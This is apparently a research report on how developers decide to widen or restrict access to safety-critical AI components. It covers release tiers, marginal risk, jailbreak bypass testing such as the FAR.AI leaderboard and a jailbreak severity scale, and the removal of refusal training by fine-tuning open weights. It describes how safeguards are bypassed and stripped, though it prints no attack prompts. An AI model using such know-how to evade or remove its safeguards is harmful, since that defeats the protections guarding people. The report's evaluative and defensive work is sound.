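# Criteria for moving safety-critical AI components between open and restricted release tiers

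## Components, access tiers and what changes when one moves

An AI system consists of separate parts, most of which its developer can release or withhold individually. The weights, the numerical parameters a model acquires in training, may be publicly downloadable or never leave the developer's servers. The filter that screens users' requests may be secret or open for anyone to copy. Developers also release parts they had withheld and restrict access to parts that turned out riskier than they expected. A part is safety-critical when its misuse, failure or absence could allow serious harm. This report is about the evidence a developer should have before widening or narrowing access to such a part.

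There is no agreed standard for deciding when to move a safety-critical component between release tiers. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, found neither an overarching standard for responsible release nor a body to write one. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which compares practice in the European Union, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, still found no commonly adopted standards for releasing advanced models openly. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) see no consensus on how to manage the risks of open models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The criteria therefore come from separate proposals, experiments and company decisions, which only partly overlap.

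### The components

An AI system can be divided into components in several ways. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) distinguishes seven layers, including training data, source code, weights, system prompts (standing instructions to a deployed model) and operational records, and argues that each has its own degree of openness. For safety, the most important division is between the model and the system around it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, which combines a language model with a separate content filter. Anyone who obtains a model's weights also receives the safeguards built into the model, but safeguards outside it stay with whoever runs the service.

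The weights contain the model's capability. Someone who holds them can run the model on private hardware, train it further, merge it with other models and pass the result on. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, changes these same weights. A developer who releases them therefore loses control of the refusals, because anyone able to retrain the model can try to remove them.

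External classifiers are smaller models that screen a request before the main model receives it, or an answer before the user does. An attacker with a private copy of the classifier could test attacks on it repeatedly without the developer seeing the failures, but other developers could use a copy to screen requests and answers for their own models. Monitors cover longer periods, searching logs for patterns across many requests or accounts. Someone who knew a monitor's exact thresholds could keep their activity below them.

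Tool permissions determine which programs, websites and accounts a model may operate, and a sandbox is a sealed computing environment that limits what the model's actions can affect. Anyone who can change these settings could turn a model that only writes text into one that takes actions. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, treat autonomy as a separate source of risk because two systems with the same raw capability can differ greatly in the harm they can do. Their scale of autonomy runs from systems that only answer direct prompts to systems that can acquire resources or modify their own deployment.

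Identity checks establish who a user is and whether they belong to an approved group. Publishing clear rules helps honest applicants, but publishing full details of how staff verify documents would also help impostors.

Two further components, test sets and vulnerability reports, are documents. Test sets are the tasks evaluators use to measure dangerous capabilities or the strength of safeguards. Publishing them lets outsiders repeat a developer's measurements, but they also tend to leak into the training data of later models, after which a good score means little. Some of the questions may also contain hazardous information. Vulnerability reports describe weaknesses in a safeguard or in software that a model has examined. A report is useful to attackers until someone repairs the weakness, so the repair is what justifies moving it to a wider tier. When Z.ai launched its model GLM-5.3 in August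 2026, it said that its cybersecurity work had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. According to My Big Plunge, in *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, the company had made 53 of them public and kept most of the others under embargo while it notified the projects.

### From staged release to structured access

The best-known early case of staged release is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in four sizes in February 2019. The company published the smallest, with 124 million parameters, immediately, but held back the larger ones for fear that they would be used for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with about 1.5 billion parameters, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts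 of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that, between these releases, OpenAI gave four research organisations early access to the larger models, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. The company also published sample outputs from all four sizes in May, so that researchers could train detectors before the largest models came out.

The evidence for the last step was mostly that OpenAI had found no direct misuse. Its monitoring of public forums turned up talk of misuse, but the people talking showed little technical skill. State agencies and sophisticated criminal groups are much harder to observe, as OpenAI acknowledged, so the monitoring was most informative about the least dangerous actors. A stronger argument was that outside groups had already built similar models, so withholding the weights gave less protection each month.

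In 2020, OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights and let approved users access the model through a web page and a programming interface (API). *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named this arrangement and set out a theory of it. Users interact with the model at arm's length, under two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may do what with the system. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls. Solaiman then placed the release options on a gradient of six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open.

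The term "staged release" has become less precise. For GPT-2, it meant releasing the weights of weaker models before those of stronger ones. The forum post *Staged release* notes that the term has no precise definition for models available only through an API, where a company may start with a weaker version, with fewer users, or with features such as fine-tuning (further training on a user's own data) switched off.

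Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 through its own services on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights, because the model had become better at finding security flaws than the company had planned. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* that the weights were released on 28 August. Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners tested the model first and that the weights followed once the safety evaluations were complete, though Z.ai co-wrote this account of its own conduct. Two weeks is short compared with Solaiman's 2023 estimate that serious research between release stages takes several weeks, months or sometimes years.

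### The ladder of access

The table lists the main tiers for a model. Gated download, in which approved recipients get their own copy of the weights, belongs between public hosting and open weights because it restricts who receives the model but gives up most control over what happens to the weights afterwards.

| Tier | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What it can patch | What it can revoke |
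|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff | All use that its systems log | Everything, at once | Any access, or the model itself |
| Vetted users, hosted | Approved people and organisations | Use tied to a known identity | Model and outer safeguards, for everyone | One user, a group or all |
| Public hosted access | Anyone who accepts the terms | Use through the service, often with weak knowledge of who is behind it | Model and outer safeguards, for everyone | Accounts, features or the service, though a banned user may return under another name |
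| Gated download | Approved recipients with a copy | Little beyond what recipients report | Only copies whose holders install the update | The legal right to use a copy, seldom the copy |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Public traces, such as modified versions on download sites | Only copies whose holders install the update | Nothing already downloaded |

The first three rows differ in degree. However many users it serves, a host can limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, replace a safeguard overnight and shut the model down. But it knows less about the people behind the accounts as their number grows.

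Solaiman describes gated download as unreliable because recipients pass files to colleagues, although it still presents a barrier. Her example of a leak is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered as a hosted model in 2022, intending to release the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical line at the point where weights become publicly downloadable, because a developer cannot recall them. Partnership on AI, in *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, adds that the developer cannot decommission the systems that others build on them. The developer also cannot choose who uses an open release, which reaches all four groups that Tse and colleagues distinguish: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams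 and actors with resources comparable to the developer's own. If a professional team removes a safeguard and posts the result, the least skilled users can use that version without knowing how to remove the safeguard themselves.

Moving one component can also disable others that have not moved. Identity checks, request filters and usage monitoring all depend on the developer controlling the interface between user and model. If the developer publishes the weights, all three stop applying to downloaded copies. Publishing a classifier's design is a much smaller step, because the developer still runs the service and can replace the classifier if attackers learn too much from it. Tse and colleagues therefore treat a change in the mode of release as a reason to retest the affected components, as they do a change in training data or in the tools a model can use. The earlier tests were run on a system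 with protections that the new tier may lack.

### Permission to use and permission to inspect

Debates about openness often treat who may use a capability and who may see how a component works as a single decision. Shevlane separates the two by pointing out that software is both a tool and a piece of information. People can use a hosted model without seeing how it works, while an auditor can read a classifier's design without having access to the unfiltered model. Other arrangements fall in between, such as letting academics run interpretability tests (studies of a model's internal workings) on weights that stay with the developer.

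How far the decision about who may use a component can be separated from the decision about who may inspect it depends on the component. The two are completely separate for a hosted classifier, since millions of people may send requests through it without knowing how it works. They are hardly separable for a test set, because a developer who can read the questions can train towards them. They are a single decision for model weights, because the file a researcher inspects is the same file that runs.

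Microsoft researchers published their chatbot model, DialoGPT, but withheld the last piece of code needed to produce text because the chatbot's replies were often offensive. This was the wrong place to split the information, since the model didn't work without that code and users who found a substitute online had full use of it. Shevlane concludes that no selection of technical information enables only the good uses of such a model, whereas a host can set rules on individual uses.

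Permission to use a model is also different from the practical ability to use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) develops this distinction in terms of resources, technical usability and utility. GLM-5.3 is open to everyone, but Cornelißen gives 217 GB as the minimum for running it, which is well beyond an ordinary computer. That requirement limits the number of users for a while, but it is a poor safeguard because it mainly stops people with few resources, and others can compress the model or host it for them.

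### Marginal risk

The usual measure of a release's risk is marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people can already do with other available tools. A component's danger in isolation does not settle whether to release it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework for assessing marginal risk and found that research at the time was insufficient to determine how much risk open models added in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

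OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025, shows why the comparison is difficult. Zhang reports that it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on the company's tests of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Compared with that closed model, the release looks like a large change, because it would make almost the same measured skill available with no host to filter requests. But two existing open models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, performed comparably, so relative to them the release adds little on this test. According to Zhang, OpenAI judged that the release could add new biological risk and went ahead with it.

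The second comparison is the right one for a decision about open weights, since it measures what an attacker gains on the day of release. But every release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically as well as each step. They also report that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with a baseline. A claim of low marginal risk is of little use unless it specifies the alternatives it assumes and the date they were available.

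### Bypass, removal and fault

Whether a component can safely move depends largely on the refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and identity checks around it. Each of these protective layers can fail in three ways.

A bypass occurs when a harmful result gets through even though the layer is running. For example, a user might find a wording that the classifier scores as harmless. Testers measure this by attacking the complete system and counting how often they succeed. A 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they had ten attempts.

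Removal means that the layer no longer runs. Someone can retrain the weights until the model stops refusing, or run them on a machine without the developer's classifier. Attacks on the hosted service don't test for removal, so the tester needs the weights, a realistic budget and a measurement of what the altered model will do. The budget can be small. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open Meta model, for less than $200 of computing.

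A safety component can fail without an attacker, for example when the server that runs a classifier times out or a software update switches off a filter by mistake. It then matters whether the system fails closed, blocking requests it cannot check, or fails open, letting them through. Engineers can test this with fault injection, in which they break the component on purpose and observe the whole system.

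Tse and colleagues point to evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. This falls between removal and fault because it partly removes the safeguard by accident. A test that covers only malicious retraining would miss this effect.

Passing one of these tests does not mean a component will pass the others. A classifier that withstands every attack on a hosted service does not protect a downloaded copy that runs without it. Refusals that survive retraining may still fail against a cleverly worded prompt, and a service that resists both may let every request through when its filter crashes. Which failure matters most depends on the release tier. Opening a hosted model to the public multiplies the number of people looking for a bypass, and faults remain a danger. When the weights are published, the developer mainly has to show that the safeguards resist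 removal.

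## Testing whether a protective layer can be bypassed

Before opening a hosted model to more people, a developer needs to know how hard its safeguards are to bypass while running. Testers attack the complete system with requests it should refuse. Researchers call a technique that extracts a harmful answer a jailbreak.

### What the tests measure

The simplest measure is the success rate, the share of attempts that produce a harmful answer. It is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker, because an amateur copying prompts from a forum and a specialist with a week to work on it will get very different rates from the same model.

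Breadth is the range of requests on which one technique works. A technique that works on almost any request in a domain can help an attacker through a project with many steps, whereas one that unlocks a single answer usually cannot. Testers call broad techniques universal, but their definitions differ. The research nonprofit FAR.AI requires success on at least three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, applies the term to techniques that work across many different requests and sets no numerical threshold.

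Testers can also record the effort a bypass takes, in money or expert hours. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives figures from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its experts needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, though the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Davies attributes the gains to engineering work on safeguards, because a model's general capability explained less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be harder to jailbreak.

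A jailbreak can also degrade the answers it extracts, an effect called the jailbreak tax. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured it with 28 jailbreaks and five biology benchmarks on five Claude models. The loss shrank as the models became more capable, and Opus 4.6, the strongest of them, lost very little under nearly all the attacks when it had the most time to reason. Degradation persisted on reasoning-heavy tasks and looked substantial in a preliminary test of agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. The study covered one model family and harmless questions, but its results are enough to show that developers shouldn't assume a jailbroken model gives poor help unless they have tested that combination of model, jailbreak and task.

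### The FAR.AI leaderboard

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models with the same attacks for FAR.AI in July 2026. They broke publicly known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, drew 1,000 combinations at random, and had an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) assemble another 500. They used 360 harmful requests, divided equally between chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

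Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so each combination was first tried on eight requests per domain. If it succeeded on at least half, it was tried on 24 new requests, and if it again succeeded on at least half, on all 72 in the domain. It counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of those 72. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, puts the total at several hundred thousand prompts.

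| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | No success; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | No success; estimated above $14,000 |

The table counts combinations that were universal in at least one domain. Expertise made a large difference on the weaker models. Against Grok 4.5, for example, about 6% of the random combinations worked, compared with 77% of the expert's. But the expert mostly exploited weaknesses that random search had already exposed, since the two methods' success rates rose and fell together across domains. A low-effort random test can therefore show where a safeguard is weak, although it greatly understates how often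 a skilled attacker would succeed there.

The results by domain suggest that a strong outer filter helped prevent universal jailbreaks. When the testers sent harmful requests without any jailbreak, the services running Grok and Gemini blocked at least 80% of the biological requests before the model answered, but none of the cyber or explosives requests. Biology was also the only domain in which random search found no universal jailbreak against either model. The filter is not the only possible explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol's service blocked very few chemical requests in advance and no universal jailbreak worked on them either.

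The dollar figures need some care. The $58 for Grok is the total spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. According to the announcement, $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain, and $24 was enough in cyber. The technical report contradicts the first claim, since the testers found no universal biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 even with expert guidance. A simple average is also too low if many of the successes are variants of one idea, so Timm and colleagues made a second estimate of what an attacker would spend before confirming a first success:

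cost ≈ price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

The last term is large because a single successful answer could be luck. By the team's calculation, an attacker needs about 103 attempts to be statistically confident that a combination clears the 75% threshold. In cyber, this raises the cost for Grok to $206 if the attacker drops unpromising combinations after eight attempts, and to $954 if they test every combination in full. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every assumption the team tried.

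The $14,000 figure, by contrast, comes from a test with no successes. When none of 1,000 random combinations works, a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would. The team converted that upper limit into an average search cost. The result depends heavily on the size of the test, and a larger test with no successes would have produced a higher figure. Readers can't use it to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, and a lucky attacker could pay less than the average.

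Some scoring errors make the weaker models look better than they are. In a human-labelled sample, the scoring software missed 23.6% of the true jailbreaks but wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the harmless answers. Scoring errors are less likely to explain the zeros, because people who read 200 randomly chosen answers from earlier Claude and GPT models confirmed no jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. The most serious gap is that they left out all attacks that adapt to the target's responses.

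FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. Under this standard, no known or easily discovered version of the tested attacks should reliably obtain practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard is based on defences that other developers already use in production, so a failure suggests a weakness the developer could have fixed. FAR.AI says that passing does not certify a model as secure. Failing is therefore a good reason not to widen access, but a model that passes still needs harder tests before its access is widened.

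### What specialist attackers find

Specialist teams have bypassed safeguards that withstood the leaderboard's attacks. UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, although OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as the company's strongest yet. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak when they tested GPT-5.5 with their own attacks.

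The same contrast appears for the two models that did best on the leaderboard. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that UK AISI jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and extended the technique to longer agent tasks within days. The security company Penligent cites an OpenAI document according to which UK AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of its testing before launch. OpenAI said it had fixed those particular attacks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

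Repairs between the tests may explain part of the difference, but the tests also involved different kinds of attacker. FAR.AI's toolkit sent fixed prompts, whereas a specialist can study each refusal and adjust the next attempt. Six hours of a specialist's time normally costs far less than $14,000, so a developer can learn little about this kind of attacker from the leaderboard's estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that many developers give their testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, such as higher limits on the number of requests. It is sensible to require this before relying on the result, because a test under tighter limits than an attacker would face makes the safeguard look stronger than it is.

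### Repeated attempts

A low success rate gives less protection than it seems to when an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each bypass attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. The probability that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the probability of at least one success is about 63%. That probability passes 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after 299.

After Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) verified the result. But a 99% block rate could still leave a persistent attacker with good odds, depending on why the other 1% of attempts succeed. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the calculation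 above applies. If the classifier always misses the same 1% of requests and always catches the rest, repeating a blocked request won't work. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than either case suggests.

Testers can find out which case applies by sending each request several times. Timm and colleagues sent each request ten times, without any jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a usable answer at least once to 15 of 180 technically detailed harmful requests, and to none of another 180 whose harmful purpose was more obvious.

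A host can also limit the number of attempts. If it closes an account after ten failures, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt has a 9.6% chance of succeeding from that account. This limit helps only while the attacker has trouble opening another account. Evaluators therefore need to consider success rates from bypass tests together with the service's rate limits, monitoring and identity checks, which all tend to be weaker in a public tier than in a vetted one.

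### Layers that miss the same requests

Developers usually put several layers between a user and a harmful answer. Multiplying the layers' error rates is a reliable way to estimate how many harmful requests get past all of them only if their errors are independent. If two layers with independent errors each miss 5% of harmful requests, both miss 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), or 25 out of 10,000.

Errors in two protective layers are often not independent, because a request worded to fool one layer may well fool another trained on similar examples. Suppose each layer misses 5% of 10,000 harmful requests. If the errors were independent, 0.25% of the requests (0.05 × 0.05), or 25, would get past both layers. If the second layer instead misses 60% of the requests that the first missed, 3% (0.05 × 0.60), or 300, get through. Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem, because the second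 layer can have an overall miss rate of 5% in both cases.

A bypass test should measure the second layer's miss rate on requests that have already passed the first. Frontier Model Forum describes testing controls individually to locate a weak component, and in combination to see how the whole system performs. Layers that examine different things are less likely to fail together. Timm and colleagues recommend combining filters on requests and answers with monitors of the model's internal activity while it works, which they consider harder to evade through wording alone in many cases.

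### The safety margin

A developer can also make a classifier harder to bypass by having it block more requests. Anthropic divides cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories. It wants to block prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which professionals also do legitimately. It would prefer to allow most low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and all benign work, such as debugging. Because no classifier separates these categories perfectly, Anthropic lets a request through only if it looks very clearly safe. It calls the extra band of blocked requests the safety margin, and it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

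The margin affects how testers should interpret a bypass. A technique that gets a low-risk request past the classifier has entered the margin but may not reach anything dangerous. If testers record only that the classifier missed a request, they can't tell this bypass from a jailbreak that unlocks exploit development.

Protective classifiers also interfere with legitimate use. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that the new classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When Resilient Cyber's writer asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, a classifier flagged the request and the service switched him to an older model. If a service receives a million legitimate requests a day, each percentage point added to the false alarm rate blocks another 10,000 of them.

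A bypass result needs a false-alarm rate beside it because a classifier that blocked everything would get a perfect bypass score. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends publishing both, with separate results for each major deployment configuration. Separate results matter because the margin may differ between tiers. Anthropic says it will block high-risk dual uses until it can better restrict them to people it knows to be trustworthy. If it later relaxes the classifier for those people, it will need to test the relaxed version separately.

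### Grading a jailbreak's severity

Once someone has found a jailbreak, the developer has to decide how serious it is. Companies and officials had no shared way of doing so when a disputed report led to Fable 5's temporary suspension in June 2026. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with industry partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

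- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack on which the technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
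- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

The sum of the scores determines a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0 regardless of its breadth.

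Assessors may then use their judgement to raise the calculated level but never to lower it. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous enough on its own, because no repair is possible soon, or because the jailbreak combines with other known weaknesses. Without this rule, adding the scores together could give a narrow, obscure technique a modest total even if it produced one extremely dangerous result. The rule also makes it harder for a company to play down a problem in its own product, but this protection is partial because the company can still use its judgement when assigning the four scores.

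Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have provided a real capability gain and so received a higher level. If a jailbreak leads a present-day model to find the same flaw, the capability gain and the level are both zero, because every scanner now detects it.

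This approach applies marginal risk to a single jailbreak, and it has the same weakness. Anthropic counts widely available models among an attacker's existing tools, so every poorly protected model on the market makes a jailbreak in the next one count as less severe. Two developers with weak safeguards could each cite the other's model to argue that a jailbreak in their own matters little. Assessors can limit this problem by naming the alternative tools and checking that they produce output of the same quality.

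The main outside criticism draws on experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and served as a model for Anthropic's scale. Resilient Cyber argues that organisations relied on CVSS scores to decide what to repair first, although the scores left out whether anyone was exploiting a flaw and whether the affected system was exposed. The CJS scale has a similar gap. Jailbreaks of a customer-service chatbot and of a model that controls a company's infrastructure could get the same level, even though the second could do far more damage. The newsletter also objects to developers maintaining the scale by which others judge their products, and would prefer a body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, to maintain it. Its writer helped found OWASP's scoring project for AI vulnerabilities, so he is not neutral, but the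 objection is sound.

CNAS proposed a different set of four axes a few days before Anthropic announced its plan. Universality, unlocks (how dangerous the extracted content is) and diffusion (how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique) roughly match Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, depth, records whether the jailbreak works in one exchange, in a long conversation or throughout an extended agent task. The CJS scale doesn't score depth separately, which is a real omission because UK AISI needed days to extend its Fable 5 jailbreak from single exchanges to agent tasks. CNAS would also have CAISI and the National Security Agency do the assessment, which would address the conflict of interest. Anthropic's scale is still a draft, and no revised version appears to have replaced it.

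### What a test that finds nothing can support

No amount of testing can show that a jailbreak doesn't exist. Resilient Cyber describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. But the decision to widen access depends on how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works, which the proof doesn't establish.

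Even a very large test measures resistance only to the kinds of attack it includes. CNAS reports that in January 2026 Anthropic's defences withstood 198,000 attempts and more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak, although some narrower ones succeeded. If those attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the success rate for universal jailbreaks below about 1 in 66,000 with attempts of the same kind. In February, UK AISI developed a stronger method of attack, and the earlier results could not be used to estimate how often it would succeed.

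A test that finds no bypass shows only that testers with stated skills, tools and time did not get a stated kind of help from a particular configuration on a particular date. This can be enough to widen access to a hosted model if the testers were at least as well equipped as the relevant attackers and the developer can detect and repair later failures quickly. The result no longer applies if the model, the classifier or the attackers' tools change substantially. It is much weaker support for releasing weights, because the developer cannot patch every copy after release.

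## Testing whether a protective layer can be removed

Someone who has a copy of a model's weights can often switch off its safeguards or train them away instead of evading them. How much work this takes depends mainly on where each safeguard is.

### Where the safeguard is

A classifier that stays on the developer's server does not protect downloaded copies of the model. Publishing the classifier alongside the weights would not stop an attacker either, because anyone who runs the model can leave it out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such external safeguards trivial to disable.

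Refusal training remains in the weights when a model is released, but it changes how the model responds more than what it knows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, cites work that describes safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around capabilities the model still has, which helps explain why retraining can undo it. Unlearning methods, which try to erase knowledge from a finished model, have not done much better. Their designers tend to report good results, but according to Casper and colleagues, even the best of these methods fail when other researchers attack them with several hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the weights using a small batch of examples.

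If a model never learned something dangerous, an attacker has to teach it, which takes suitable data as well as computing power. This is the reason to filter dangerous material out of the data for pretraining, the long first phase in which a model acquires most of its knowledge. A related method confines the dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters during training, so the developer can delete them before release. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues point out in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) that this method can produce two versions of a model, one with the capability for trusted users and one without it for everyone else.

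A developer could also publish most of the weights and keep the rest on its own server, so that nobody can run the whole model without that server. Attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts of small models, but Casper and colleagues found little research on how much harder this becomes as the model or the hidden part grows.

### What a removal test should measure

Before opening the weights, a developer should have a capable team modify the model and measure the dangerous capability of the modified version. Tests of the unmodified model can greatly understate that capability. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers retrained it, the model scored above the company's baseline for human experts.

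The team first has to define the attacker it is imitating, including their skills, budget and access to data. It should try several methods, because a safeguard that withstands one may fail against another. It also has to check that the modified model is still competent, since a model that agrees to everything but gives useless answers poses little threat. Finally, it should compare the modified model with a fixed danger threshold and with what attackers can already obtain. The second comparison gives the marginal risk.

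Few developers have published tests of whether a protective layer can be removed. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with hostile fine-tuning before release. Their examples are mostly from 2025, so later releases may have changed this.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b before releasing it. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

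OpenAI researchers first trained the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general ability. They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on specialist material and improved its use of a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking exercises in which it could run commands on a computer. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from dangerous in that area.

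According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether attackers could bring the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. For comparison, Wallace and colleagues used o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below High, and the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

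| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better than all three |
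| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | About equal | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran the outside tests with OpenAI. The tests did not include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after the analysis was complete.

In cybersecurity, retraining made little difference. The model's score on professional-level exercises rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed a single task without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and mistakes with tools. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. An attacker searching open-source code in private might be able to make that many attempts,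 but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either area. Wallace and colleagues expected any added biological capability to be small, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with other open models probably makes gpt-oss look riskier than it was, because the team retrained only gpt-oss to measure its worst case. The comparison with the High threshold is weaker evidence, because it depends on OpenAI having classified o3 correctly. The researchers may also have underestimated what an attacker could achieve. They acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small, that their tools were simple, and that they did not try further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

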